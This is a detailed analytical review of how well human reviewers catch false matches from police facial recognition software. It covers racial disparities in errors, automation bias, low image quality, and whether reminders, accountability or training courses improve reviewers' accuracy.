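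The researchers grouped the wrong matches by the strictest threshold each pair would pass. In the loosest band, where an algorithm falsely matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, volunteers accepted 8.5% of the wrong matches. In the strictest band, between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%. Their sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.81 to 1.24, and they became more inclined to answer "same person", presumably because the faces looked more alike. A reviewer who catches nine in ten errors at a loose threshold may therefore catch fewer at a stricter one. The stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors overall, because the software's false matches become about a hundred times rarer while the reviewers' failure rate rises two and a half times.

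At a 79% rejection rate, reviewers would let through about 208 of the 990 wrong returns for Black women in the National Physical Laboratory's test, and 8 of the 40 for Black men. If reviewers made up the difference through caution, they would also reject most correct matches. With a sensitivity of 1.24, reviewers who accepted only 0.4% of wrong faces would accept about 8% of right ones, compared with 26% at the sensitivity of 2 assumed earlier.

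These figures could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for police work. The volunteers had no training, and the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band. But every picture was sharp and front-facing, and the lookalikes came from only 2,087 people, far fewer than a police database holds.

The share of wrong matches that volunteers accepted also depended on the algorithm. In the strictest band, it varied nearly twofold between the four products. The Home Office is replacing its algorithm, so a rejection rate measured with the old one may not hold for the new one.

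### Poor images

Images of the volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's test had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) tested much lower resolutions in *Peepers & Pixels*. They shrank police mugshots of Black and White men and asked 100 untrained people to compare each one with a sharp photograph. They chose difficult pairs with the help of ArcFace, an open-source algorithm, and then ran ArcFace on the same test.

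| Pixels between the eyes | Correct, all pairs | Correct, different people | Certainty | ArcFace correct, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Certainty would be 100% if every answer were a definite yes or no. It barely changed as accuracy fell to chance, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a blurred match is right. Participants could answer "unsure", which counted as incorrect, so the lowest scores do not mean that people did worse than guessing, or that they wrongly accepted every stranger they failed to reject. Between 10 and 30 pixels, the software was far more accurate than the people who would be checking it.

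Real footage is harder to compare than shrunken mugshots because it adds shadows and awkward angles. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Norell and colleagues with surveillance images, in which 17 forensic experts were right on 94–99% of the best images and 45–54% of the worst. The experts became less certain as the images got worse. In an experiment by Keval and Sasse, participants found the inner features of the face hard to make out in the poorest video, particularly on people with darker skin. Human review would therefore be weakest for some of the people whom the software most often gets wrong.

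Merino and colleagues recount the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false face match, that of a man named Williams. The police search in Detroit used a poor-quality still from a shop's camera, and two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. The photograph from Williams's expired driving licence was ninth on one list. His current licence photograph was also in the database but appeared on neither list. The analyst noted the poor quality of the still but found several features consistent with Williams.

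### Faces of another race

People are more accurate with faces of their own race than with those of other races, which is called the other-race effect. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) defines it as an interaction between the viewer's race and the race of the face, so it is different from some faces being harder for everyone. Psychologists generally explain it by experience, as people learn to use the features that distinguish the faces around them. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, found the effect in a matching task, but people who did well with their own race also did well with others. A police force that chose skilled reviewers would probably get better decisions about people of every race, though the reviewers could still be less accurate with races other than their own.

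Greater caution could correct the other-race effect if people only applied a looser criterion to other-race faces, but not if they were also less sensitive to differences between those faces. Research on face memory points to both. *Effects of Changes in Background Colour* cites meta-analyses in which people falsely recognised other-race faces more often than own-race faces. In *Differences in Looking at Own- and Other-Race Faces Are Subtle and Analysis-Dependent*, White participants were less sensitive to differences between Chinese faces than between White faces, and applied a stricter criterion to White faces. But they were no less sensitive to African faces than to White ones, so the effect does not apply equally to every group.

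The size of the effect in matching is uncertain. For *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (2023), Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues asked 54 Black and 51 White people to compare difficult pairs of faces of each race. Median AUCs ranged from only 0.60 to 0.67, but the researchers had picked pairs that were about equally hard for both groups, so the similar scores cannot show that the effect is small. They also describe an older, more informative comparison, which used software from 2006. People were slightly more accurate with faces of their own race, whereas the algorithms were much less accurate on faces from outside the region where their developers worked.

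Contrary to expectation, White and colleagues found that participants judged passport candidate lists more accurately for non-White applicants (52.3% correct) than for White ones (48.1%), mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces for the non-White applicants. The researchers, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that the software found closer lookalikes for White applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are White. The reviewer's own race may therefore matter less than how closely the strangers on the list resemble the applicant.

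This leaves open whether reviewers err most where the software does. A White reviewer may also find two Black women harder to tell apart. But software that is poor at distinguishing Black women may return some who look plainly different to a person, and a reviewer could easily reject those. Either way, a modest difference in reviewers' error rates between groups would not change the result much. If reviewers accepted 21% of wrong faces for Black men and 25% for Black women, the ratio of 25 to 1 would rise to about 30 to 1. At 17% for Black women, it would fall to about 20 to 1.

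To tell whether more careful operators can offset a biased system, researchers would need to measure how often operators reject the software's own false matches for each racial group. Edakoth and colleagues reported results for each algorithm but not by the race of the people pictured. For police reviewers, not even an overall rejection rate is available. White and colleagues told Parliament that trials of live face recognition had not reported how accurate the operators were. Experiments have included British police officers mainly as a comparison group, such as the 20 officers who watched the lecturers and 65 of the 106 novices in the proficiency test. None of those 65 had professional experience of comparing faces.

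## How the system's suggestion changes the reviewer's judgement

Most of the experiments described so far measured how well people compare faces without knowing a computer's result. Police reviewers know that every face on a candidate list is there because the software scored it as similar to the probe image. If that knowledge makes them more willing to accept a match, they will reject fewer wrong faces than those experiments suggest.

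Psychologists call this risk automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) uses the term for cases where technology "usurps rather than supplements" an examiner's judgement.

The system's suggestion can lead the reviewer into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion, for example by confirming a lookalike because the software ranked him first. These errors harm innocent people in the database. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to look for something the system did not flag. An investigator whose search returns nothing may conclude that the burglar has never been in custody, when the software missed his photograph. A reviewer may also skim the bottom of a long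 list and pass over the right face. Errors of omission add to the matches that the software misses.

### The same faces with different labels

One way to measure the effect is to show people the same pair of faces with different labels. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) did this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces. The rest compared 12 difficult pairs of strangers' faces on paper, with no time limit, and rated their certainty on a seven-point scale.

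One group saw only the faces. Two other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people". One of these groups was told that a computer had chosen the label, and the other that a person had. For each pair of faces, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels gave no real information about the faces.

| Label | Different people accepted as a match | Same person accepted as a match | All pairs correct |
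|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

The labels changed which mistakes people made far more than how many they made. Sensitivity (d′) did not differ reliably between the conditions, but the criterion changed. People required less similarity to answer "match" when the label read "same person", and more when it read "different people". Answers in the middle of the scale shifted by about one step, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces showed the same person.

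A police reviewer is always closer to the "same person" condition, because the software returns only faces it has scored as similar. Knowing that a computer has proposed the match lowers the reviewer's criterion for accepting it, which works against any instruction to be careful, since caution raises that criterion.

At these rates, reviewers who saw no label would let through 188 of the 990 wrong returns for Black women in the worked example, and reviewers who saw the label "same person" would let through 248. For Black men, the figures would be 8 and 10 out of 40. The ratio between the groups stays at about 25 to 1, but reviewers who saw the label would let through more innocent people from both. The increase from 19% to 25% is uncertain because it compares results from separate groups of volunteers, and their margins of error overlap. The difference between the two labels, 25% against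 17%, is much more certain.

Howard and colleagues also found that it made no difference whether volunteers believed the label came from a computer or a person, even though 18% of those asked distrusted other people to identify someone and only 8% distrusted computers. This result is relevant to the investigating officer's second look at a match that a colleague has accepted. Suppose the reviewer and the officer each accept 25% of wrong faces instead of 19%, and their mistakes are otherwise independent. Then 62 of the 990 wrong returns for Black women pass both checks, instead of 36.

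### What happens when people come to trust the labels

People have no reason to rely on labels that are right half the time. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) used labels that were right more often than wrong. They ran three experiments with 30 students each. The students compared 210 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed different people, since impostors are also rare at passport control. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% read "unresolved".

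The students in the first experiment had instructions to ignore the labels, and those in the second had instructions to check each pair carefully.

| Task and type of pair | Correct when the label was right | Correct when it read "unresolved" | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore labels, same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore labels, different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check pairs, same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
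| Check pairs, different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Wrong labels lowered accuracy in both experiments. With a false "same" label, the students who were checking correctly rejected 48% of strangers, down from 69%. A false "different" label also led students to reject more genuine matches.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to build trust by removing every wrong label from the first 140 pairs and giving the students feedback on the first 70. When wrong labels appeared in the last 70 pairs, students were less accurate on wrongly labelled pairs than on correctly labelled ones, by 25 percentage points for pairs of the same person and 39 points for pairs of different people.

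The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student saw only one pair of different people with a wrong label in that last part, so the accuracy on such pairs comes from 30 answers. When Fysh and Bindemann pooled both types of pair, accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs was significantly lower than in the first experiment, but not significantly lower than in the second. The results suggest that a run of correct suggestions makes the next wrong one harder to catch, but the size of the effect remains unclear.

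### Assisted people compared with the system alone

Neither of these experiments used labels from a real algorithm, which tends to make its mistakes on particular kinds of pairs. They also did not measure how well the people who saw the labels performed without them. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) dealt with both problems in five experiments with members of the British public.

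Participants judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with the line "Computer says" followed by "same" or "different". Half of the pairs showed the same person. The real algorithm behind the simulation made no mistakes on any of the pairs, so the researchers had to add some. In most of the experiments, they added them to the pairs that the algorithm had come closest to misjudging.

| Simulated system | System alone | People before assistance | People with assistance |
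|---|---|---|---|
| Gave answers only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Also gave similarity scores | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| High accuracy, disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| High accuracy, not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Low accuracy, disclosed | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Low accuracy, not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

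The accurate systems raised people's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, while control groups without assistance did not improve. These gains are evidence against the view that a computer's suggestion only makes human judgement worse.

On average, assisted people always did worse than the accurate system would have done alone. In the first experiment, they made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs, while the system made two. Even if they accepted both of the system's mistakes, they must have overruled about 12 of its 82 correct answers, although the researchers had truthfully told them that it was right 97.6% of the time.

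They also failed to correct many of the system's mistakes. When the system wrongly answered "same" in that experiment, the share of people who judged the pair correctly fell by 15 percentage points. This figure comes from only two pairs of faces, but a later experiment had a similar result. Carragher and Hancock placed the system's errors on pairs that at least 89% of unaided people had judged correctly, expecting people to overrule these obvious mistakes and beat the system. Accuracy on those pairs fell, and the assisted group still did worse than the system alone.

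However, people did not follow the system blindly. A system that was right only 54.8% of the time did not significantly lower their accuracy, even when they had heard only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They may have noticed its mistakes and discounted its advice. This result is less reassuring about the software police are more likely to use, which is usually right and makes occasional mistakes that are harder to notice.

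These results don't mean that police would do better without a reviewer. The accuracy figures treat rejecting a correct match and accepting a stranger as equally bad. A reviewer who rejects many correct matches would score badly but still protect people whom the software wrongly returned. In a police search, the reviewer can overrule the software only by rejecting a face, which loses the investigation a lead if the match was correct and protects someone if it was wrong.

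Carragher and Hancock also measured how closely human accuracy was related to the algorithm's similarity scores. The correlation was 0.56 for pairs of the same person but only −0.27 for pairs of different people, meaning that people were somewhat more likely to be fooled by strangers whom the algorithm scored as similar. The weaker correlation leaves room for people to catch false matches that the software scores highly, but they lose part of that advantage if they defer to the software on those pairs.

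The system's answers influenced people most on the pairs they found hardest. This could affect the gap between groups as well as the total number of errors. If reviewers find faces of another race harder to compare, they may rely more on the software for those faces. None of the experiments described here tested this directly.

### Real output and the effect of trust

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues tested people under conditions closer to real work. They showed participants the true output of a highly accurate system and used faces that reflected London's ethnic mix. Only 10% of the pairs showed different people. Participants who saw just "match" or "no match" leaned further towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Those who saw a similarity score were just as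 accurate but did not show the same shift. No participant was as accurate as the system, which made no mistakes.

People who gain the most from a good system may also miss more of its errors. In an online follow-up to the simulated-system experiments, 160 Americans used a system that was right on 95% of pairs. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, and the 130 who trusted the system improved more than the 30 who did not. But the system made two mistakes in each person's assisted session. Without assistance, both groups had been right on about 78% of pairs of this kind. When shown the system's wrong answer, the trusting group was right on 53% and the distrustful group on 67%.

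The comparison rests on two pairs per person, and the researchers had not planned it. But it does show why a rise in reviewers' overall accuracy can be misleading. Most of a good system's answers are correct, so someone who agrees with all of them will look like an excellent reviewer but catch none of its errors. Fifteen of the 160 participants judged every assisted pair correctly, accepting all 38 correct answers and overruling both wrong ones.

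### Scores and personal details on a candidate list

Besides the faces the software picked out, a candidate list may show a similarity score or details from a person's record. Stewart and Kukucka tested both with 149 American adults, who each completed two simulated searches. Each search showed a suspect from real surveillance footage and three lookalikes the researchers had found online. All three lookalikes were presumably innocent, so the correct answer was always "none of them".

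In one search, the researchers randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the suspect, participants rated the face with the top score 4.2 on average, the middle one 3.6 and the lowest 3.2. Yet the scores had no effect on whom they picked, perhaps because even 84 sounds high. Of the 110 people who named a culprit, almost exactly a third chose each candidate.

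In the other search, the researchers randomly described one man as previously convicted of similar crimes, one as already in prison when the crime took place and one as a former member of the US Coast Guard. These descriptions did affect the choice. Of the 84 people who named a culprit, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 26% the prisoner and 23% the former coastguard. Strictly, this is contextual bias rather than automation bias, because the misleading information did not come from the software's comparison, but a reviewer may meet both on the same screen. British police search custody photographs, so the reviewer already knows that police have detained everyone on the list at least once.

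The experiment cannot establish that a criminal record is more misleading than a score, because the candidates' race also differed between the two searches. The candidates were all White in the search with scores and all Black in the search with personal details, and 69% of the participants were White. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that people may be more open to bias when they compare faces of another race, because those comparisons are harder.

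The experiment also cannot show how much the software's involvement raised the overall error rate. Three-quarters of participants named an innocent man in the search with scores, but no control group did the same search without believing that a computer had selected the faces.

### What amateurs can show about trained staff

All the participants in these face experiments were amateurs. Carragher and Hancock accept that people recruited for a small payment may take the task less seriously than professionals do. Inattention was a problem for Stewart and Kukucka, who had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one error in a six-item check on what they had seen. Only 21 of the 149 participants met that standard, so the researchers kept everyone.

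Studies of amateurs can still show that a suggestion changes how people judge faces, and which kinds of error result. Amateurs also reasonably represent some of the people who use the technology. Passport staff have done no better than students at comparing faces, and Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government audit in which only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

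We cannot infer the size of the effect in trained reviewers from results with amateurs. It could be smaller, because forensic examiners take more time and tend to be more cautious about declaring a match, or larger, because people who work with an accurate system every day may come to trust it more. Skill at comparing faces does not in itself protect against bias. In one experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, misleading information about a mock crime scene influenced experienced investigators as much as students.

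The best test of professionals comes from fingerprints, where examiners also receive a ranked list from a computer. Dror and Wertheim studied 23 qualified examiners in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), and published the main experiment with colleagues in a journal in 2012. They hid test material in the examiners' ordinary casework, so the examiners had their usual reasons to be careful, which no online experiment can reproduce.

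Each examiner received 160 crime-scene marks of medium or low quality, with a list of 10 or 20 candidate prints for every mark. Most lists contained no match. In the rest, the researchers put the matching print first, near the top, near the bottom or last. The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every print, which gave 55,200 comparisons.

Examiners declared 49 false matches, mostly near the top of the list. Some may have been misclicks, because in 37 cases the examiner had marked more than one print on the same list as a match, although only one could be right. The other 12 false matches also clustered towards the top.

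This pattern fits automation bias, but it could also reflect how similar the prints looked. The researchers seem to have moved only the matching print in this experiment, so the other prints near the top were probably also the closest lookalikes. Dror and Wertheim reply that some examiners chose a wrong print near the top even though the right one was further down the same list. This is some evidence of automation bias, but a close lookalike could fool an examiner whatever comes after it. If the possible slips are excluded, there were also too few such cases to rule out chance.

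The evidence on missed matches is more complicated. The examiners missed 27% of the matching prints, and about as many when the print was first on the list as when it was last. But they spent longest on prints at the top, and in quick comparisons they were more likely to miss a match lower down, which looks like the second form of automation bias. Examiners missed more matches when the list was shuffled in one follow-up experiment, but shuffling made no clear difference in another. The scores beside the prints had no consistent effect on errors.

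Even if all 49 false matches were genuine errors, the examiners wrongly identified somebody on no more than 1.3% of the lists. They did far better than the passport staff, who made errors on about half of their lists of faces. Part of the difference must come from caution, since the examiners also missed more than a quarter of the true matches. The database also helped, because it held prints from just over 3,000 people and so contained few close lookalikes. A national database would contain many more, and the examiners' error rate might not stay this low when searching one.

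### Officers' decisions during live trials

The Metropolitan Police's early trials of live face recognition show what officers do outside an experiment. Fussey and Murray (2019) examined these trials in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. According to Davies (2019), they had access to six of the ten trials held between June 2018 and February 2019.

The software suggested 42 matches in those six trials. The Enfield Independent reports that officers rejected 16 of them and that eight of the 42 proved correct. So officers treated 26 matches as credible, and fewer than a third of those were correct.

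News coverage focused on the other 34 alerts, or 81% of the total. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings. However, the 81% describes the software's alerts and includes the 16 that officers rejected, so it does not mean that police stopped the wrong person in four out of five cases.

The officers' rejection rate is harder to work out. If every alert that police did not confirm was wrong, officers rejected 16 of 34 wrong alerts, or 47%. Some unconfirmed alerts may have been right, because the researchers counted as correct only the eight they could accept with "absolute confidence". But even if ten of the 18 unconfirmed alerts that officers found credible had been right, the rejection rate would have been only 67%. Untrained volunteers who compared sharp photographs of lookalikes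 rejected 79% to 91.5% of wrong matches.

The officers' task was different, though, because they had to judge a moving person from a camera still within seconds. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people depend more on the system's answer when they are in a hurry. An officer may also accept a doubtful alert because a conversation can settle the question. Accepting the alert is then a decision to approach someone rather than a final identification, but the person is still stopped even if the match is wrong.

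The trials therefore show that officers let many wrong alerts through, but not why. To measure automation bias, researchers would have to compare officers' decisions on the same images with and without an alert. There were also only 42 alerts, so a few different decisions would have changed the percentages considerably.

Live alerts are now much more accurate. Only ten of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, so an officer who accepted every one would have been right more than 99% of the time. That long run of correct suggestions resembles the conditions Fysh and Bindemann created to build trust before they reintroduced wrong labels, so officers today may reject a smaller share of wrong alerts than officers did in 2019. Retrospective reviewers with long candidate lists have less reason to trust each suggestion, because nearly all the faces they see are wrong. The order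 of the list may mislead them more, if they expect the right face to be at the top.

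## Whether asking for more care makes reviewers catch more errors

In December 2025 the Home Office responded to the evidence of bias by reminding police of checks they were already supposed to make. Such a reminder helps if reviewers make mistakes because they are not trying hard enough. It helps less if they look carefully and still cannot tell two strangers apart, or if the computer's suggestion has made them more willing to accept a match. In experiments, telling people to check has had little effect. Explaining how people come to rely too much on a computer has worked better, though people who received the explanation still missed many errors.

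Asking reviewers to be more careful can also seem to work when it only makes them reject more matches, including correct ones. So it matters whether researchers found that reviewers became better at telling correct matches from wrong ones (higher sensitivity) or only less willing to accept matches (a stricter criterion).

### Attention and rare errors

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps and press a key when it occasionally jumped a double step. They missed more of the double steps as the two hours went on, and most of the decline in detection came early. Psychologists use the term "vigilance" for this kind of sustained watching for something rare.

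Face comparison shows a similar decline. According to *Understanding face matching*, people in long sessions can become less accurate with pairs of different people while staying about as accurate with pairs of the same person. Time pressure has the same effect. A tired or hurried reviewer would then accept more strangers without accepting more correct matches, which is a loss of sensitivity as well as a looser criterion. An instruction to look hard at every face could add to the problem by lengthening the session, since a list of 200 faces takes more than half an hour at ten seconds each.

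People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Mueller and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Papesh and Goldinger. Participants missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs showed different people, and nearly 50% when only 10% did. Other researchers have found the effect in professionals too.

The cause seems to be a change in what people expect. In *You shall not pass*, 20% of the pairs were mismatched for some participants and 20% were matched for others, and each group made more errors on the rarer type. This suggests that participants shifted their criterion for calling a pair a match, because a general loss of ability or effort would have increased errors on both types.

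The effect should therefore vary with the kind of police search. The Metropolitan Police's live alerts are now almost always right, so wrong matches are even rarer there than in Papesh and Goldinger's experiment. On a long candidate list, right matches are rare. Habit should make a reviewer with such a list more likely to overlook the right face than to accept a wrong one, which protects innocent people but hinders the investigation. But if police set the threshold so high that most returned faces are correct, a reviewer in a retrospective search is in much the same position as an officer receiving live alerts.

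Reviewers presumably form these expectations from all their searches. If police search for the same mix of people they arrest, only about 1% of searches are for Black women. The software could be wrong far more often in those searches without changing what reviewers expect, so they would keep judging those matches by habits learned from searches for other people.

### Telling people to check

The most direct test of reminders comes from aviation research. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes experiments in which students operated a simple flight simulator. They steered, followed a map and watched four gauges while an automated aid announced when they needed to press a button. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

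In the first experiment, 80 students worked with or without the aid. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.2. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other occasions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although they could have caught the mistakes by checking the map or the gauges.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. They knew that it made mistakes and followed it anyway. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events and students without it to 84.

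Skitka and her colleagues then tried several ways of getting people to check the aid. The second experiment had 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Half of them saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. In training, some learned that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group learned that they must check, and was also taught about the tendency to rely too much on automated aids, the two kinds of error that result, and how to prevent them.

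| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically reliable difference. The difference between "could" and "must" may be due to chance, and the word "Verify" had no detectable effect. None of these measures reduced the number of events people missed when the aid did not flag them.

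A second crew member did not help either. In each pair, the student acting as co-pilot had to help monitor the instruments while solving multiplication problems, and a less busy partner might have caught more errors. Skitka also mentions a companion study in which automation bias persisted among pairs of professional pilots, but that study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

The reissued police guidance, as the Home Office describes it, most resembles telling people that they must check. The explanation worked better. Students who heard it followed a third fewer wrong instructions than those given ordinary training, but they still followed 43% of them. If an explanation had the same proportional effect on reviewers who accept 10% of wrong faces, they would accept 67 of the 990 wrong returns for Black women in the worked example instead of 99, and about 3 for Black men instead of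 4. Fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups would not change.

The effect is probably smaller with faces. Skitka's students could learn the right answer with certainty by looking at an instrument, so they mainly needed to be persuaded to look. A face reviewer who checks carefully only gets a second comparison, which could also be wrong. Skitka also reported errors rather than sensitivity, so we can't tell whether students who had heard the explanation also refused more correct instructions.

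### Warning people that the system makes mistakes

A face-matching experiment comes closer to separating these possibilities. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) changed what people believed about an algorithm while keeping the algorithm the same. Their 94 participants, nearly all living in Germany and recruited through universities, compared pairs of men's faces. For three sets of pairs, they saw the algorithm's advice, which was right about 93% of the time. The screen gave the algorithm's accuracy as 95% for one of these sets, 70% for another and unknown for the third. Participants judged a fourth set without advice.

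The 70% label made people follow the advice less, but it did not make them better at comparing faces. The researchers' statistical model implies that when the advice was wrong, a typical participant judged about 73% of pairs correctly under the 95% label and 79% under the 70% label. When the advice was right, those figures were about 95% and 94%. Because the advice was usually right, the small loss roughly cancelled the larger gain, and overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two labels.

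Police might still want that exchange, since they may consider a wrongful arrest worse than a lost lead. But the experiment doesn't measure the exchange for police, because it combined cases where the algorithm wrongly answered "match" with cases where it wrongly answered "mismatch". Only the first kind sends an innocent person's photo to a police reviewer. A general warning about the system would also give reviewers no reason to treat matches for Black women differently.

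Experience of a poor system may not help much more than a warning does. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports its authors' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard bad algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Carragher and Hancock's participants did discount a system that was wrong nearly half the time, but mistakes that frequent are easy to notice. The article also cites British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, but they may have had other information about the family, while a reviewer of face matches usually has only the two pictures.

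In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Skitka's explanation did reduce the errors, though it didn't prevent them all, so police could reasonably adopt it. But it left more than half of the errors in place, so it cannot justify the confidence that the Home Office reported.

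### Holding people accountable

Another way to ask for care is to tell people they will have to answer for their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people were less likely to rely uncritically on an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the earlier experiment with 80 students, those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). People who rely on the aid may describe it that way afterwards, so the correlation does not prove that feeling responsible prevents errors.

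*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found by contrast that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check more and make fewer errors, but this finding came only from a later analysis, and those pilots may already have been more careful.

The difference may be because students have little at stake until an experimenter gives them a reason to care, whereas pilots are already responsible for the safety of a flight. Police reviewers are probably more like the pilots. They know that a false match can lead to an arrest, so reminding them of their responsibility may have little effect.

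*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* gives a more favourable result, again with students. Fifty-two students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. The researchers counted all identification errors. Accountable students may have looked harder at the targets or merely trusted the aid less.

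How accountability affects reviewers would also depend on which mistakes come to light. A wrongful arrest can become public, but nobody may ever learn that a reviewer rejected the right face. Reviewers who expect blame only for wrongful arrests have a good reason to reject every doubtful match. They would then reject more of the wrong faces without getting any better at comparing faces.

### Courses in comparing faces

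Training, unlike a reminder, could in principle make people better at comparing faces. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven courses for staff who compare faces at police forces, passport offices, border agencies and similar bodies. Most took place on a single day, and all taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison. Fewer than half mentioned that comparing strangers' faces is difficult, and only two referred to research on how often people get it wrong.

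The researchers then tested people before and after four of these courses. Control groups took either unrelated training, such as workplace safety, or parts of courses that had already proved ineffective.

| Course | People trained | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, 1 hour each | 60 students | None on any of three tests |
| Classroom course, half a day | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | None on any of three tests |
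| Classroom course, 3 days | 32 officers and staff of a UK police service | A gain on sharp photographs, none on casework images |

The results are evidence that the short courses don't work, not just a failure to find an effect. For the online courses, the results were 33 to 111 times more likely if the courses did nothing than if they worked. For the half-day course, they were 5 to 14 times more likely. Many of the half-day trainees had taken earlier courses, but those who had not did no better.

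The three-day course is the most relevant here because its trainees did the same work as police reviewers. It introduced them to the slow comparison of features that forensic examiners use. Afterwards they scored 93% on a version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test in which both pictures are sharp and were taken on the same day, a statistically significant improvement. They did not improve on a test that their own police service had supplied, which paired good photographs with poorer ones such as camera stills. They scored 72% on that test, and the students in the control group scored 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that poor images may not hold enough detail for comparing features to help.

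About half of the pairs in these tests showed the same person, so extra caution would have reduced errors on one kind of pair and increased them on the other, with little effect on the total. The gain on the Glasgow test is therefore reasonable evidence of better sensitivity. The lack of any gain on casework images suggests that sensitivity did not improve where police need it, although a small gain could have gone undetected with only 32 trainees.

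After the half-day course, 93% of the trainees believed they had become more accurate, compared with 31% of the control group, who had taken a course in conflict resolution. If a police force asked its reviewers whether their training had worked, most would say yes, whether or not their accuracy had improved. Reviewers who wrongly think they have improved may also be less likely to doubt a convincing match.

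Some ways of comparing features have made people more accurate, but they have not always helped them reject false matches. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* describes an earlier experiment in which people rated the similarity of eleven features before deciding whether two faces matched. Rating the features made them more accurate with pairs of the same person but not with pairs of different people. In a police search, reviewers using this method would confirm more correct matches but would be no better at rejecting innocent people.

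Training reviewers to focus on the most useful facial features looks more promising. When Towler's group asked forensic examiners to rate features, their ratings of ears and of marks such as scars and moles were the best guide to whether two faces matched. Untrained people gave these features too little weight. According to *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, a course that taught novices to concentrate on these features raised their accuracy by 6%, almost half of professional examiners' advantage over novices.

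A gain of that size would be valuable if it carried over to police work. The illustrative reviewer, with a sensitivity of 2, judges about 84% of pairs correctly when half of them show the same person. Adding six percentage points, for a total of about 90%, would correspond to a sensitivity of about 2.6. The reviewer could then still accept 76% of right faces while accepting only about 3% of wrong ones, down from 10%. In the worked example, 31 Black women and 1 Black man would be wrongly identified instead of 99 and 4, so the ratio of women to men again stays the same. The estimate assumes that the picture is sharp enough to show an ear or a mole.

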